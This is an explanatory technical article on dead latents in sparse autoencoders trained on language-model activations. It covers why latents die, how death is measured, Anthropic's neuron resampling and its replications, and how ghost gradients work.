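# Resampling, ghost gradients and the problem of dead latents in sparse autoencoders

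## What a dead latent is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few meaningful pieces. It has thousands or millions of hidden units, and each should activate only for one kind of input. During training, some of these units, sometimes most, permanently stop activating on any input, and researchers call them dead. Papers call the units "neurons", "features" or "latents". "Latent" is the least confusing term, since "neuron" also refers to units of the model under study. The AI company Anthropic published two remedies for dead latents, neuron resampling in October 2023 and ghost gradients in January 2024, but was using neither by April 2024.

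Researchers train SAEs because of how language models store information. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction. These directions overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

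If that is right, the natural units of analysis are directions, there are more of them than neurons, and few are active on any one token. Finding such a set of directions from examples is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate way to solve it that takes little compute. The Anthropic team chose SAEs partly because they scale to billions of examples and partly because the team worried that stronger methods might recover directions that the language model itself cannot use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) later applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code.

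### The 2023 autoencoder and how to measure it

Bricken and colleagues worked on a transformer with a single layer, whose main block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from that block, one vector per token. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The SAE recenters the data by subtracting the pre-encoder bias b from the input x, and adds b back at the end. This bias is initialized to the geometric median of the dataset. Row i of the matrix W is the encoder vector wᵢ of latent i, the direction the latent reads from the input, and cᵢ is the latent's bias. The latent's pre-activation is wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero to give the activation fᵢ. Column i of D is the decoder vector dᵢ, the direction the latent writes into the reconstruction x̂, and it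 always has length one. The residual r = x − x̂ is the part of the input that the reconstruction misses.

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. Researchers found that latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors tilted away from one another, which keeps one latent from firing on inputs that activate a similar one.

Training minimizes, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

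where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, a charge on the total amount of activation. The coefficient λ sets the exchange rate between the two. (In practice the team averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector, which only changes what a given λ means.) The fixed length of the decoder vectors closes a loophole. Without it, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half.

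Researchers judge a trained SAE by a few metrics. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Reconstruction error is usually normalized so that always guessing the mean activation scores 1. Loss recovered measures how well the language model performs when x̂ replaces the real activations, on a scale from 0 (activations set to zero) to 1 (activations untouched). The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, illustrates the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. With 131,072 latents on a one-layer model and λ at 2, about 100 latents were active per token, the normalized error was 0.03 and loss recovered was 98.3%. Raising λ to 10 reduced L0 to 20, but the error rose to 0.13 and loss recovered fell to 91.4%.

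Loss recovered overstates the quality of weak SAEs, because deleting a layer's activations damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that their largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

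A latent's feature density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. A dead latent has a density of zero, or one too low for anyone to have observed it firing. Bricken and colleagues report typical densities between one in a thousand and one in a million. The densities of all the latents in an SAE add up to its L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of latents, and it tends to shrink as SAEs get wider.

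### Why a dead latent stays dead

Gradient descent works by asking, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moving it the other way. For a single input, the effect of raising latent i's activation is

gᵢ = λ − 2 r·dᵢ

The first term is the extra penalty. The second is the gain from adding more of the decoder vector dᵢ to the reconstruction, which is large when dᵢ points along the residual. If the pre-activation is positive, the gradient for the encoder vector wᵢ is gᵢ(x − b). If it is negative, the gradients for wᵢ and the latent's bias cᵢ are exactly zero, because the ReLU is flat there and a small change to either parameter leaves the output at zero. The decoder vector's gradient, −2fᵢr, is also zero because fᵢ is zero. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input therefore gets no update to any of its own parameters.

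In a two-neuron example, activations are never negative, as is true after a ReLU, which is where Bricken and colleagues took theirs. λ is 0.1, and b and c are held at zero for now. Latent 1 has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder vector. Latent 2 has the encoder vector (−0.6, −0.8) and the decoder vector (0, 1). On the input (0, 2), their pre-activations are 0 and −1.6, so neither latent fires, the reconstruction is (0, 0), and the squared error is 4. The residual, (0, 2), lies exactly along latent 2's decoder vector. Latent 2's g is 0.1 − 4 = −3.9, so even a slight increase in its activation would reduce the loss steeply. But its encoder vector gets no gradient, because the ReLU multiplies −3.9 by zero. Since both entries of the encoder vector are negative and no input has a negative entry, the same thing happens on all other inputs, and the vector stays at (−0.6, −0.8) however long training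 lasts.

A second latent has the same decoder vector as the dead one, and its encoder vector, (−0.6, 0.1), differs only in the second entry. On the input (0, 2) it fires weakly, at 0.2. The residual is (0, 1.8), g is −3.5, and the gradient on the encoder vector is (0, −7). One step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the encoder vector to (−0.6, 0.17). The latent now fires at 0.34 on the same input and is starting to become useful.

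Latent 2 can recover only if the bias b moves. The whole SAE shares b, so it keeps changing as training corrects the errors of the live latents. If b moved from (0, 0) to (0, 2), latent 2's pre-activation on the input (2, 0) would rise from −1.2 to +0.4, and it would start to learn again. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this route by freezing the shared bias during training. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations then stayed dead until training ended. A dead latent can therefore recover through the bias, but only by luck, because nothing steers the bias toward reviving it. A silent unit in an ordinary deep network is more likely to recover, because the layers below it keep changing and may send it new inputs. The layers below an SAE belong to a language model that has already been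 trained, so they do not change.

Any activation rule that outputs a constant zero for the latents it turns off blocks their gradient, just as the ReLU does. This includes the rules that later replaced the ReLU.

### How training silences a latent

In the 2023 design, the L1 penalty is the obvious candidate for why latents fall silent in the first place. According to the formula for g, an update raises a latent's activation only if r·dᵢ, the overlap between the residual and the decoder vector, exceeds λ/2. Early in training, the decoder vectors point in roughly random directions. In 512 dimensions, a random unit vector overlaps with a given residual by only about 4% of the residual's length, and the overlap is negative half the time. If the residual has length 1 and λ = 0.1, the overlap must exceed 0.05, and a random decoder vector falls short roughly seven times in eight. Each time, the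 update lowers the latent's pre-activation on that input.

A new latent therefore has to become useful before it stops firing altogether. Training can turn its decoder vector toward something useful only on inputs where the latent fires, and most of those firings also bring the latent closer to never firing.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives this account and describes the L1 penalty as "killing off features before they find a useful direction". It also notes that some of the language model's neurons are only ever weakly active, so subtracting b leaves a nearly constant value on each of them. Encoder weights of the opposite sign on those neurons produce a constant negative contribution, which acts as a second negative bias on top of c. Every update that lowers an activation can do so through both c and these weights.

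The team offered this as a hypothesis, based on the weights of a cluster of latents that were almost dead, and reported that some of its implications held on larger models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later trained SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they had chosen. Ordinary L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents as long as the L1 coefficient rose gradually from the start of training, which in their runs meant over the first third. This fits the hypothesis, since a gradual rise avoids putting a strong penalty on latents that have not yet learned a direction. However, dead latents may be easier to avoid on artificial data than on a real language model.

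The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because SAEs without any L1 term also have dead latents, and in some models the shape of the activations leaves many latents dead before the first training step. Other training choices matter as well. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues listed the ones they had linked to higher death counts:

- a learning rate that is too high
- batches that are too small
- redundant data, meaning too many tokens from the same passage or repeated passes over the same dataset
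- too many training steps
- the choice of optimizer

They gave no measurements for any of these, so the list is best treated as practitioners' experience. The first item is easy to explain, since one oversized step can push a latent below zero on every input. Gao and colleagues also noticed, anecdotally, that lower learning rates left fewer latents dead. The item about training steps is odder. Longer training killed more of the almost-dead latents, nearly all of which were uninterpretable anyway. The number of dead latents can therefore rise without the SAE getting worse, and a low count can leave out latents that are effectively dead.

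### How long a silence counts as death

Nobody can run an SAE on every possible input, so a "dead" latent is always one that did not fire over some limited amount of data. That amount has varied widely. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million vectors at 8,192 per step. Three months later, the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which introduced ghost gradients, used 2 million tokens, about a fiftieth as many. By April, Anthropic's training recipe used 10 million samples. Templeton and colleagues checked their finished SAEs on 10 million tokens in May, and OpenAI adopted that figure from them in June.

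Other papers use different figures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 steps, which hold between 10 and 50 million tokens. It counts a latent as dead if its largest activation stays below a small threshold, while most other papers require exactly zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 1 million samples. Simon and colleagues use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 fresh ones afterwards. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, sets no number and counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

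If a latent has density p and fires independently from token to token, the probability that it never fires in N tokens is about e^(−pN). The table gives the chance that a working latent is counted as dead.

| Window | Used by | Fires once in 100,000 tokens | Once in 1 million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
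| 10 million | Anthropic (April 2024), Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 2 million | Anthropic (January 2024) | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| 1 million | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues (after training) | 37% | 90% | 99% |

A density of one in a million is still within the range that Bricken and colleagues called typical. If ten thousand working latents had that density, none would be classed as dead under the 2023 definition, about 1,400 would be under the January 2024 definition, and about 9,000 would be in a test on 100,000 examples. The error is somewhat larger on real text than the formula predicts, because firings cluster. A latent for Arabic script fires repeatedly within one document and then not at all in thousands of others.

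A short window can be reasonable, but a wider SAE needs a longer one. Simon and colleagues justify their short window by reporting that death rates leveled off by about 100,000 examples in the language, vision and biological models they studied. Their standard SAE has 8,192 latents, of which 64 fire on each input, so the average latent fires on nearly 1% of inputs, and one that stays silent for 100,000 examples is very unusual. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues has 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token. Its average latent fires on less than one token in 100,000, so the same window would be useless there.

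Latents that fire rarely have been mislabeled as dead. Some of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with very low L0 appeared to have many dead latents, but on inspection these latents did fire occasionally, though far less often than once per window. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that counts over a single batch are noisy because rare but meaningful latents are often counted as dead.

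Long windows also have a drawback, because they delay rescue procedures during training. A latent does not count as dead until it has been inactive for the whole window. At the 2023 batch size, 2 million tokens is about 244 steps, compared with 12,500 steps under the original rule. The choice of window can also affect the finished SAE. OpenAI's procedure retrains any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues point out that this makes one in 10 million a sort of minimum density for their latents.

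Death rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. Different definitions alone may explain a gap between 2% and 7%, but probably not a gap between almost none and 70% on SAEs of similar width and sparsity. Comparisons within one paper are much safer because every run uses the same window.

### What dead latents cost

A dead latent does no harm after training. It contributes zero to every reconstruction, so deleting it would not change any output on the data used to identify it as dead. During training, however, it wastes compute, because calculating its pre-activation on each token takes as much work as it does for a live latent. The total compute for training an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of steps.

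The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show how quickly the waste can mount. About 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. That leaves roughly 2.7 million live latents in the middle SAE and 11.7 million in the largest, so making the dictionary eight times as wide bought a little over four times as many working latents. (Given how low the average density is at that width, some of the 65% may be rare and not dead.)

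Dead latents also reduce the dictionary's effective size. Simon and colleagues calculate that an SAE with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Each surviving latent then has to cover more, and several concepts may end up sharing one latent, which is the problem the SAE was meant to solve. Rare concepts are likely to suffer most, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally need a wider dictionary before any latent represents them.

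Dead latents also harm reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they trained SAEs without countermeasures, and described the resulting error as "substantially worse". Bricken and colleagues found that reinitializing dead latents during training lowered the total loss and increased the number of interpretable latents.

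## Neuron resampling and its replications

Bricken and colleagues used a procedure they called neuron resampling, which overwrites a dead latent's weights directly because training cannot revive a latent that gets no gradient. They took the new weights from inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Random weights would have been simpler, but a latent that starts with them is likely to stop activating again.

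### The six steps

The published recipe runs as follows.

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the latent's new decoder vector.
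5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored state for every weight and bias that has changed.

The window in step 1 is half as long as the gap between checks, so a latent that gets new weights at step 25,000 has until step 37,500 to settle before the next check's window begins. The run lasts a million steps, and all four checks fall in its first tenth. Bricken and colleagues give no reason for stopping so early. The schedule leaves every resampled latent at least 900,000 steps to train, but a latent that dies after step 87,500 is never resampled.

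The 819,200 inputs in step 2 are equal to 100 training batches. A kind of input that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about eight times in this sample, but a single batch would usually contain none.

Squaring the loss in step 3 makes the inputs with the highest loss more likely to be chosen. Three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 3 have squared losses of 1, 4 and 9, so their probabilities are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The worst input has a 64% chance of selection, compared with 50% if the probabilities were proportional to the plain loss. Since the loss is mostly a squared error, an input with a residual twice as long has about four times the loss and sixteen times the probability. Always choosing the worst input would favor high losses even more, but it would give every dead latent the same direction.

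The new decoder vector points along the whole input rather than the residual. If the SAE already reconstructs most of an input and misses only one part, the new latent starts out largely duplicating other latents, and training has to turn it toward the missing part.

In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the dead latent had the encoder vector (−0.6, −0.8), and the input (0, 2) had a squared error of 4. Suppose the draw assigns this input to the latent. Its decoder vector becomes (0, 1). The one live latent has an encoder vector of length 1, so the new encoder vector is (0, 0.2). The latent now fires at 0.4 on the input (0, 2), and the squared error falls to 2.56. The gradient on the encoder vector, which was zero before resampling, is now (0, −6.2). One step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the activation to 0.52.

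An encoder vector of length 1 would have reconstructed that input perfectly at once. The factor of 0.2 keeps the new latent from overshooting on other inputs, many of which resemble the chosen one but already have live latents that reconstruct them well. Bricken and colleagues call the small encoder vector and the zero bias crucial because together they ensure that the latent fires only weakly and interferes little with the rest of the SAE.

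The zero bias also has a drawback. Without a negative bias, a resampled latent fires on every input whose centered activation has a positive dot product with its encoder vector, which could be close to half of all inputs. If resampling revives a thousand latents at once, L0 could jump by several hundred until training makes them more selective.

Step 6 resets the state of the optimizer, Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and it sets the size of each update by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. Averages from the old weights are not useful for updating the new ones. With Adam's usual settings, though, they decay to almost zero over 12,500 steps in which the latent doesn't fire, so the reset probably matters most in versions of the procedure that also overwrite latents that still fire occasionally.

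Resetting Adam's averages to zero can make the next updates too large, because the average of squared gradients fills up about a hundred times more slowly than the average of gradients. Adam corrects for this at the start of training, but the correction has worn off by step 25,000. Unless the code also restarts Adam's step counter, a steady gradient can push a resampled parameter's updates to more than six times their normal size within the first dozen or so steps, which can easily kill the latent again.

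### What Anthropic reported

Bricken and colleagues reported that this procedure did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights, but they published no figures for either comparison. They had made their changes to the standard autoencoder at different points in the project, and the changes could affect one another, so they offered "intuition and anecdotal evidence" instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one change at a time). In their rough ranking by importance, resampling came after the pre-encoder bias and letting encoder and decoder vectors differ.

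They also suggested a link to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that training succeeds when some part of a network happens to start with good weights. On that view, each resampling gives the dead latents another chance at good starting weights.

Bricken and colleagues reported that the loss spiked at each resampling and that resampling too often made training diverge. Both problems would be expected if resampled latents initially fire on far too many inputs. The SAE needs time to adjust to one group of resampled latents before the next is introduced. The team expected someone to find a better method and said they were looking for one themselves.

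### Latents that are almost dead

Resampling only helps latents that have stopped firing entirely. To examine the others, Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of feature density on a logarithmic scale. Many of these had two peaks, which in one run were at densities of about one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They called the group around the lower-density peak the ultralow density cluster. They reported informally that almost all latents in the higher-density group were interpretable, while almost none in the cluster were. They took the cluster to be an artifact of SAE training with no counterpart in the language model.

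The SAE they studied most closely has 4,096 latents, of which 168 (4%) never fired on 100 million examples. Another 292 (7%) belonged to the cluster, defined here as latents that fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. They left both groups out of their analyses.

Latents in the cluster fire too rarely to be useful but too often to count as dead. Over 12,500 steps, a latent with a density of one in 10 million fires about ten times on average, so the resampling rule would almost never select it.

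Density alone does not always identify these latents. In SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups overlapped in density, but Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also using each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, one of several outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, replicated it and described the results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, using 2 billion tokens and about 12 hours on a single GPU. The main finding held up, since six of the first eight ordinary latents he inspected seemed interpretable.

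Almost-dead latents were a much bigger problem in Nanda's SAE than in Anthropic's. About 60% of his latents were in the ultralow cluster, which left roughly 6,500 in ordinary use. None were completely dead, so counting only dead latents would have missed the problem. His cutoff for the cluster was one in 10,000, a hundred times looser than Anthropic's, but the histogram had two clearly separate peaks, so the cutoff probably does not explain the difference. Removing the whole cluster reduced loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

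Nanda's version of resampling was simpler than Anthropic's. Every 120 million tokens, it gave fresh random weights to any latent that had fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. This made it hard for any latent to stay dead, which may be why none were dead. Nanda suspected that the random weights also caused the larger cluster.

Within the cluster, 97.5% of the encoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average. (For two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the typical figure is about 0.02.) On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. The decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions. A second SAE with a different random seed produced a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction, at a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. When a new SAE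 was forced to keep its weights perpendicular to that direction, it formed another cluster that shared a different one.

A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it changes. At a density of one in 10 million, a latent would fire only about 800 times in Anthropic's entire run. If all these latents are dying, they should converge on the encoder direction that keeps their pre-activations below zero on the most inputs. This would explain why they share a direction and why the inputs that activate them have no common topic. Nanda found the argument fairly persuasive.

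One of Nanda's observations does not fit this explanation well. Dying latents should fire less and less often, but after about 1.6 billion tokens the cluster in Nanda's run began firing more often. Its firing rate eventually rose above the resampling threshold, so its latents were no longer reset. A bug may have contributed to this. Nanda's code did not keep the decoder vectors at unit length, which may have let the SAE partly avoid the L1 penalty.

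Anthropic's February 2024 account of the L1 penalty also explains the shared encoder vector. Latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on the few weakly active neurons that supply the second negative bias. Nearly all other latents have similar weights on those neurons, but also large weights on other neurons. If a latent never becomes useful, training pushes those other weights toward zero and leaves only the shared ones. The shared weights depend on the language model's neurons, so a new random seed produces the same encoder direction. The decoder vectors look random because training never pushed them toward a target.

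This would also explain why Nanda's cluster lacked large negative biases, which had puzzled the commenter. Anthropic's cluster had them, as one would expect of latents that training suppresses. In Nanda's SAE, much of the negative bias may have been in the encoder weights.

The problem grew with width. In Anthropic's widest SAEs, most latents ended up in the cluster, which the team described as a barrier to training larger SAEs. But the cluster does not always appear. Nanda later used the same settings to train SAEs on a two-layer model, this time training on the output of the neuron layer instead of the neurons themselves. These SAEs had few ultralow latents and some truly dead ones.

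### Conmy's ranking of training tricks

The first attempt to compare resampling with other parts of the recipe came from Arthur Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Conmy trained SAEs on the same one-layer model as Nanda and judged them by L0 and loss recovered. The ranking, from most to least important, was:

1. the width of the SAE
2. resampling
3. lowering the learning rate and raising it again, at the start of training and after each resampling
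4. the learning rate itself
5. shuffling the training data, which may not matter at all

Conmy resampled at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, using a slight variation on Anthropic's method of selecting inputs. In almost every run, the loss recovered rose sharply at these points. L0 also jumped, as expected from the zero bias, but soon fell back to only slightly above its earlier level.

Conmy also tested a simpler alternative, random new weights, on several SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Random weights gave a slightly lower L0 than Anthropic's method but a much lower loss recovered. This supports Anthropic's claim that the choice of new weights matters and makes Nanda's guess about the large cluster more plausible.

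The third item was not in Anthropic's paper. Conmy cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value right after each resampling and raised it back over 1,000 steps. This noticeably improved loss recovered in SAEs with 131,000 latents, though by less than using Anthropic's new weights instead of random ones did. Conmy did not say why it works. One likely reason is that the lower learning rate offsets the oversized Adam updates described above, since Adam's average of squared gradients takes roughly 1,000 steps to build up again.

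Lower learning rates produced fewer dead latents, as Anthropic had reported, but the SAEs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without any gain in loss recovered. Surprisingly, Conmy's three runs without shuffling were among the best, even though Bricken and colleagues had warned that too many tokens from the same passage lead to more dead latents.

Conmy presented the ranking as a set of guesses from a quickly written post. Most runs covered only about 245 million tokens, or 60,000 steps, so they included just the first two resamplings, and Conmy stopped the learning-rate runs especially early. The runs also did not include a direct comparison with an SAE trained without resampling. The evidence for second place is the jump in loss recovered within each run, and part of that jump may come from the higher L0, since an SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs better. But L0 barely rose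 in many runs, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which followed both Anthropic's and Conmy's recipes on small GPT-2-style models, reports that resampling generally raised loss recovered. There is less support for the shuffling result. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that shuffling was important on a larger model with passages of 2,048 tokens. Conmy's earlier passages had only 128 tokens, so neighboring inputs may have been less repetitive.

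### Resampling in other code and on larger models

Shehper's public code repository, *sparse dictionary learning*, is the closest reproduction of Anthropic's setup. It trains an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and applies all six steps of the resampling recipe at the original four points in training, but its run is half as long as Anthropic's.

Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller introduced a more widely applicable version, the dictionary_learning library, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023). They followed what they called Anthropic's "wacky scheme" for resampling and released SAEs for all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model. They also raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, because Adam was causing too many latents to die in the first few steps. Marks later read Conmy's post and added the same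 gradual increase after each resampling.

Two groups used resampling on models with about 7 billion parameters. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) resampled five times while training SAEs on Mistral 7B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues were testing a new SAE design that separates whether a latent activates from how strongly it activates. They mostly followed Anthropic's procedure on Google's Gemma-7B and added Conmy's learning-rate schedule.

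| Source | Model | Latents per SAE | Resampling | Alive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | 4,096 | 4 times | 96% |
| Shehper | One-layer model | 4,096 | 4 times | 93% |
| Nanda | One-layer model | 16,384 | Every 120 million tokens, random weights | 100%, but 60% in the ultralow cluster |
| Marks and Mueller | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Every 30,000 steps | 59% to nearly 100%, depending on layer |
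| Marks and Mueller | Pythia-70m | 32,768 | Every 30,000 steps | 12% to 23%, depending on layer |
| *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* | Mistral 7B | 65,536 | 5 times | About 98% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 196,608 | Anthropic's procedure with a learning-rate drop | 1% to nearly 100%, depending on run |

These works do not all define a dead latent the same way, so small differences between their figures mean little. Shehper's figures are close to Anthropic's, and only 5% of the live latents in that SAE were in the ultralow cluster. The full recipe therefore seems to work reliably on a model and an SAE like those Anthropic designed it for.

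Results varied widely elsewhere. Most latents in the wider Pythia SAEs died despite resampling, and Marks and Mueller thought that their L1 penalty, three times as strong as for the narrower SAEs, had been too high. In later layers, the narrower SAEs instead had many latents that fired very often. Marks and Mueller speculated, with very low confidence, that their resampling schedule was the cause. Resampled latents tend to fire very frequently at first, and those resampled at the last opportunity, step 90,000 of 100,000, may not have had time to become selective. Anthropic's early cutoff for resampling avoids this problem.

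A follow-up test in the comments removed all 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens in one of these SAEs. L0 fell from 175 to just under 40, while loss recovered fell from 90% to 78%. The frequent latents therefore accounted for most of the L0 but only a modest share of the performance.

On Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the death of latents unpredictable. Two of their runs on the same layer used the same L1 coefficient and differed only slightly in learning rate (0.001 and 0.00075). About 3% of latents were alive after the first and 36% after the second. The strength of the penalty was no reliable guide either. In the two middle layers they studied, the runs with the strongest penalties generally kept more than 90% of their latents alive, while the runs with the weakest penalties lost more than 80%. If the L1 penalty were the main cause of death, the pattern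 should run the other way. (The published tables cover only the runs with the best trade-offs between L0 and loss recovered, so the full set may look different.)

Resampling also made it harder for them to tune other settings. It raised both L0 and loss recovered, as Conmy had found, so when two runs used different penalties, resampling could account for part of the difference in their sparsity. After just over a billion tokens, resampling generally stopped bringing improvements.

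Some researchers still use the method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a version of it to SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and have no L1 penalty. Unlike Anthropic's, this version resamples latents that have fired fewer than five times in the window, so it can include some that are almost dead. It also skips the random draw and uses the input with the largest residual in the current batch. Different latents can still get different directions from the same input, because each decoder vector can be nonzero only in its own fixed subset of entries. Finally, resampling switches off when more than 80% of latents are dead, a limit that five of Marks and Mueller's six wider SAEs would have exceeded by the end of training.

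## How ghost gradients work

Resampling disturbs training each time it overwrites a group of latents. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic published an alternative called "Ghost Grads" that avoids this overwriting. It adds a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient, even though they still contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

### The algorithm

Let zᵢ be latent i's pre-activation. Each training step then runs as follows.

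1. Run the SAE normally and compute the residual r = x − x̂ and the reconstruction loss R = ‖r‖².
2. Flag every latent that has not fired in the last 2 million tokens as dead.
3. Run the SAE a second time with only the flagged latents, and use an exponential in place of the ReLU. This gives the ghost output u = Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) dᵢ, summed over the flagged latents.
4. Multiply u by s = ‖r‖ / (2‖u‖), which makes it half as long as the residual.
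5. Compute the ghost loss G = ‖r − su‖².
6. Multiply G by q = R/G, which makes it equal in size to the reconstruction loss.
7. Add the result to the total, which becomes R + λ Σᵢ fᵢ + qG.

The ghost output excludes the shared bias b, because the ordinary reconstruction already contains it. (*A note on ghost grads*, an explainer for people implementing the method, stresses this because some outside code added b by mistake.)

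The exponential activations are used only in the ghost loss. They never enter x̂, and the L1 penalty does not apply to them. Once training raises a flagged latent's pre-activation above zero on some input, the latent fires in the ordinary pass, loses its flag and trains like any other. If it then goes another 2 million tokens without firing, it is flagged again. Joseph Bloom (2024), who used the method in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, compared this to "buoyancy", since it keeps pushing latents back up instead of reviving them at a few fixed points.

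Resampling points a latent in the direction of a whole input, while the ghost loss compares dead latents only with the residual. Jermyn and Templeton considered the residual a promising place to add live latents.

### Why the exponential

Unlike the ReLU, the exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so its gradient is never zero. Jermyn and Templeton chose it for these properties, which mean that a dead latent can contribute more to the ghost output only if its pre-activation becomes less negative.

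Removing the ReLU would also let gradients through, but it could push a dead latent further from firing. Suppose the latent has the decoder vector (−1, 0) and a pre-activation of −2. Without any activation function it would output −2 × (−1, 0) = (2, 0). If the residual is (3, 4), that output explains part of it, so training would increase the output by making the pre-activation even more negative.

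The exponential has to be applied to the pre-activation, before the ReLU. Bloom's first version applied it after the ReLU, which outputs zero for a dead latent, so every dead latent's ghost activation was exp(0) = 1 and its encoder vector got no gradient, as in ordinary training. The mistake was easy to miss because the finished SAEs looked good. Between 14% and 20% of latents were dead in the four earliest layers of GPT-2 Small that Bloom studied, and almost none were dead in the later ones. Bloom later attributed these low counts to having also made the SAEs narrower, and found that a corrected version did reduce the number of dead latents. A low count is therefore weak evidence that ghost gradients work, unless the comparison holds everything else fixed.

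The exponential also gives more weight to latents that are close to firing. A latent with a pre-activation of −2 contributes 55 times as much as one at −6, and its encoder gradient is larger by the same factor if their decoder vectors are equally useful. Step 4 scales every latent's contribution by the same number, so these ratios don't change.

### What the gradient has to ignore

Training software computes gradients by tracing how the loss depends on each weight. A programmer can declare a quantity constant, and the software then ignores how it depends on the weights. Jermyn and Templeton do this for the scale factor s and for the reconstruction loss R inside q, and the method would fail if they didn't.

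Ghost gradients hold the scale factor s constant when computing gradients. If s could vary and only one latent were dead, its pre-activation would get no gradient, because raising it would make u longer and s smaller by exactly enough to keep su half as long as the residual. With several dead latents, training could change the mixture of their outputs but could not push their pre-activations up as a group. Holding s constant prevents this cancellation, so the gradient treats a higher pre-activation as producing a longer output.

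The rescaling factor q raises a similar problem. Its denominator is G, so the product qG always equals R. If the software computed gradients through q as well as G, the ghost term would give dead latents no gradient. Jermyn and Templeton mention only R as a constant, but an implementation has to hold G constant inside q as well. If R were not held constant, the ghost term would add a second copy of the reconstruction loss to the live latents' training, which has the same effect as halving the L1 coefficient and would make the SAE less sparse.

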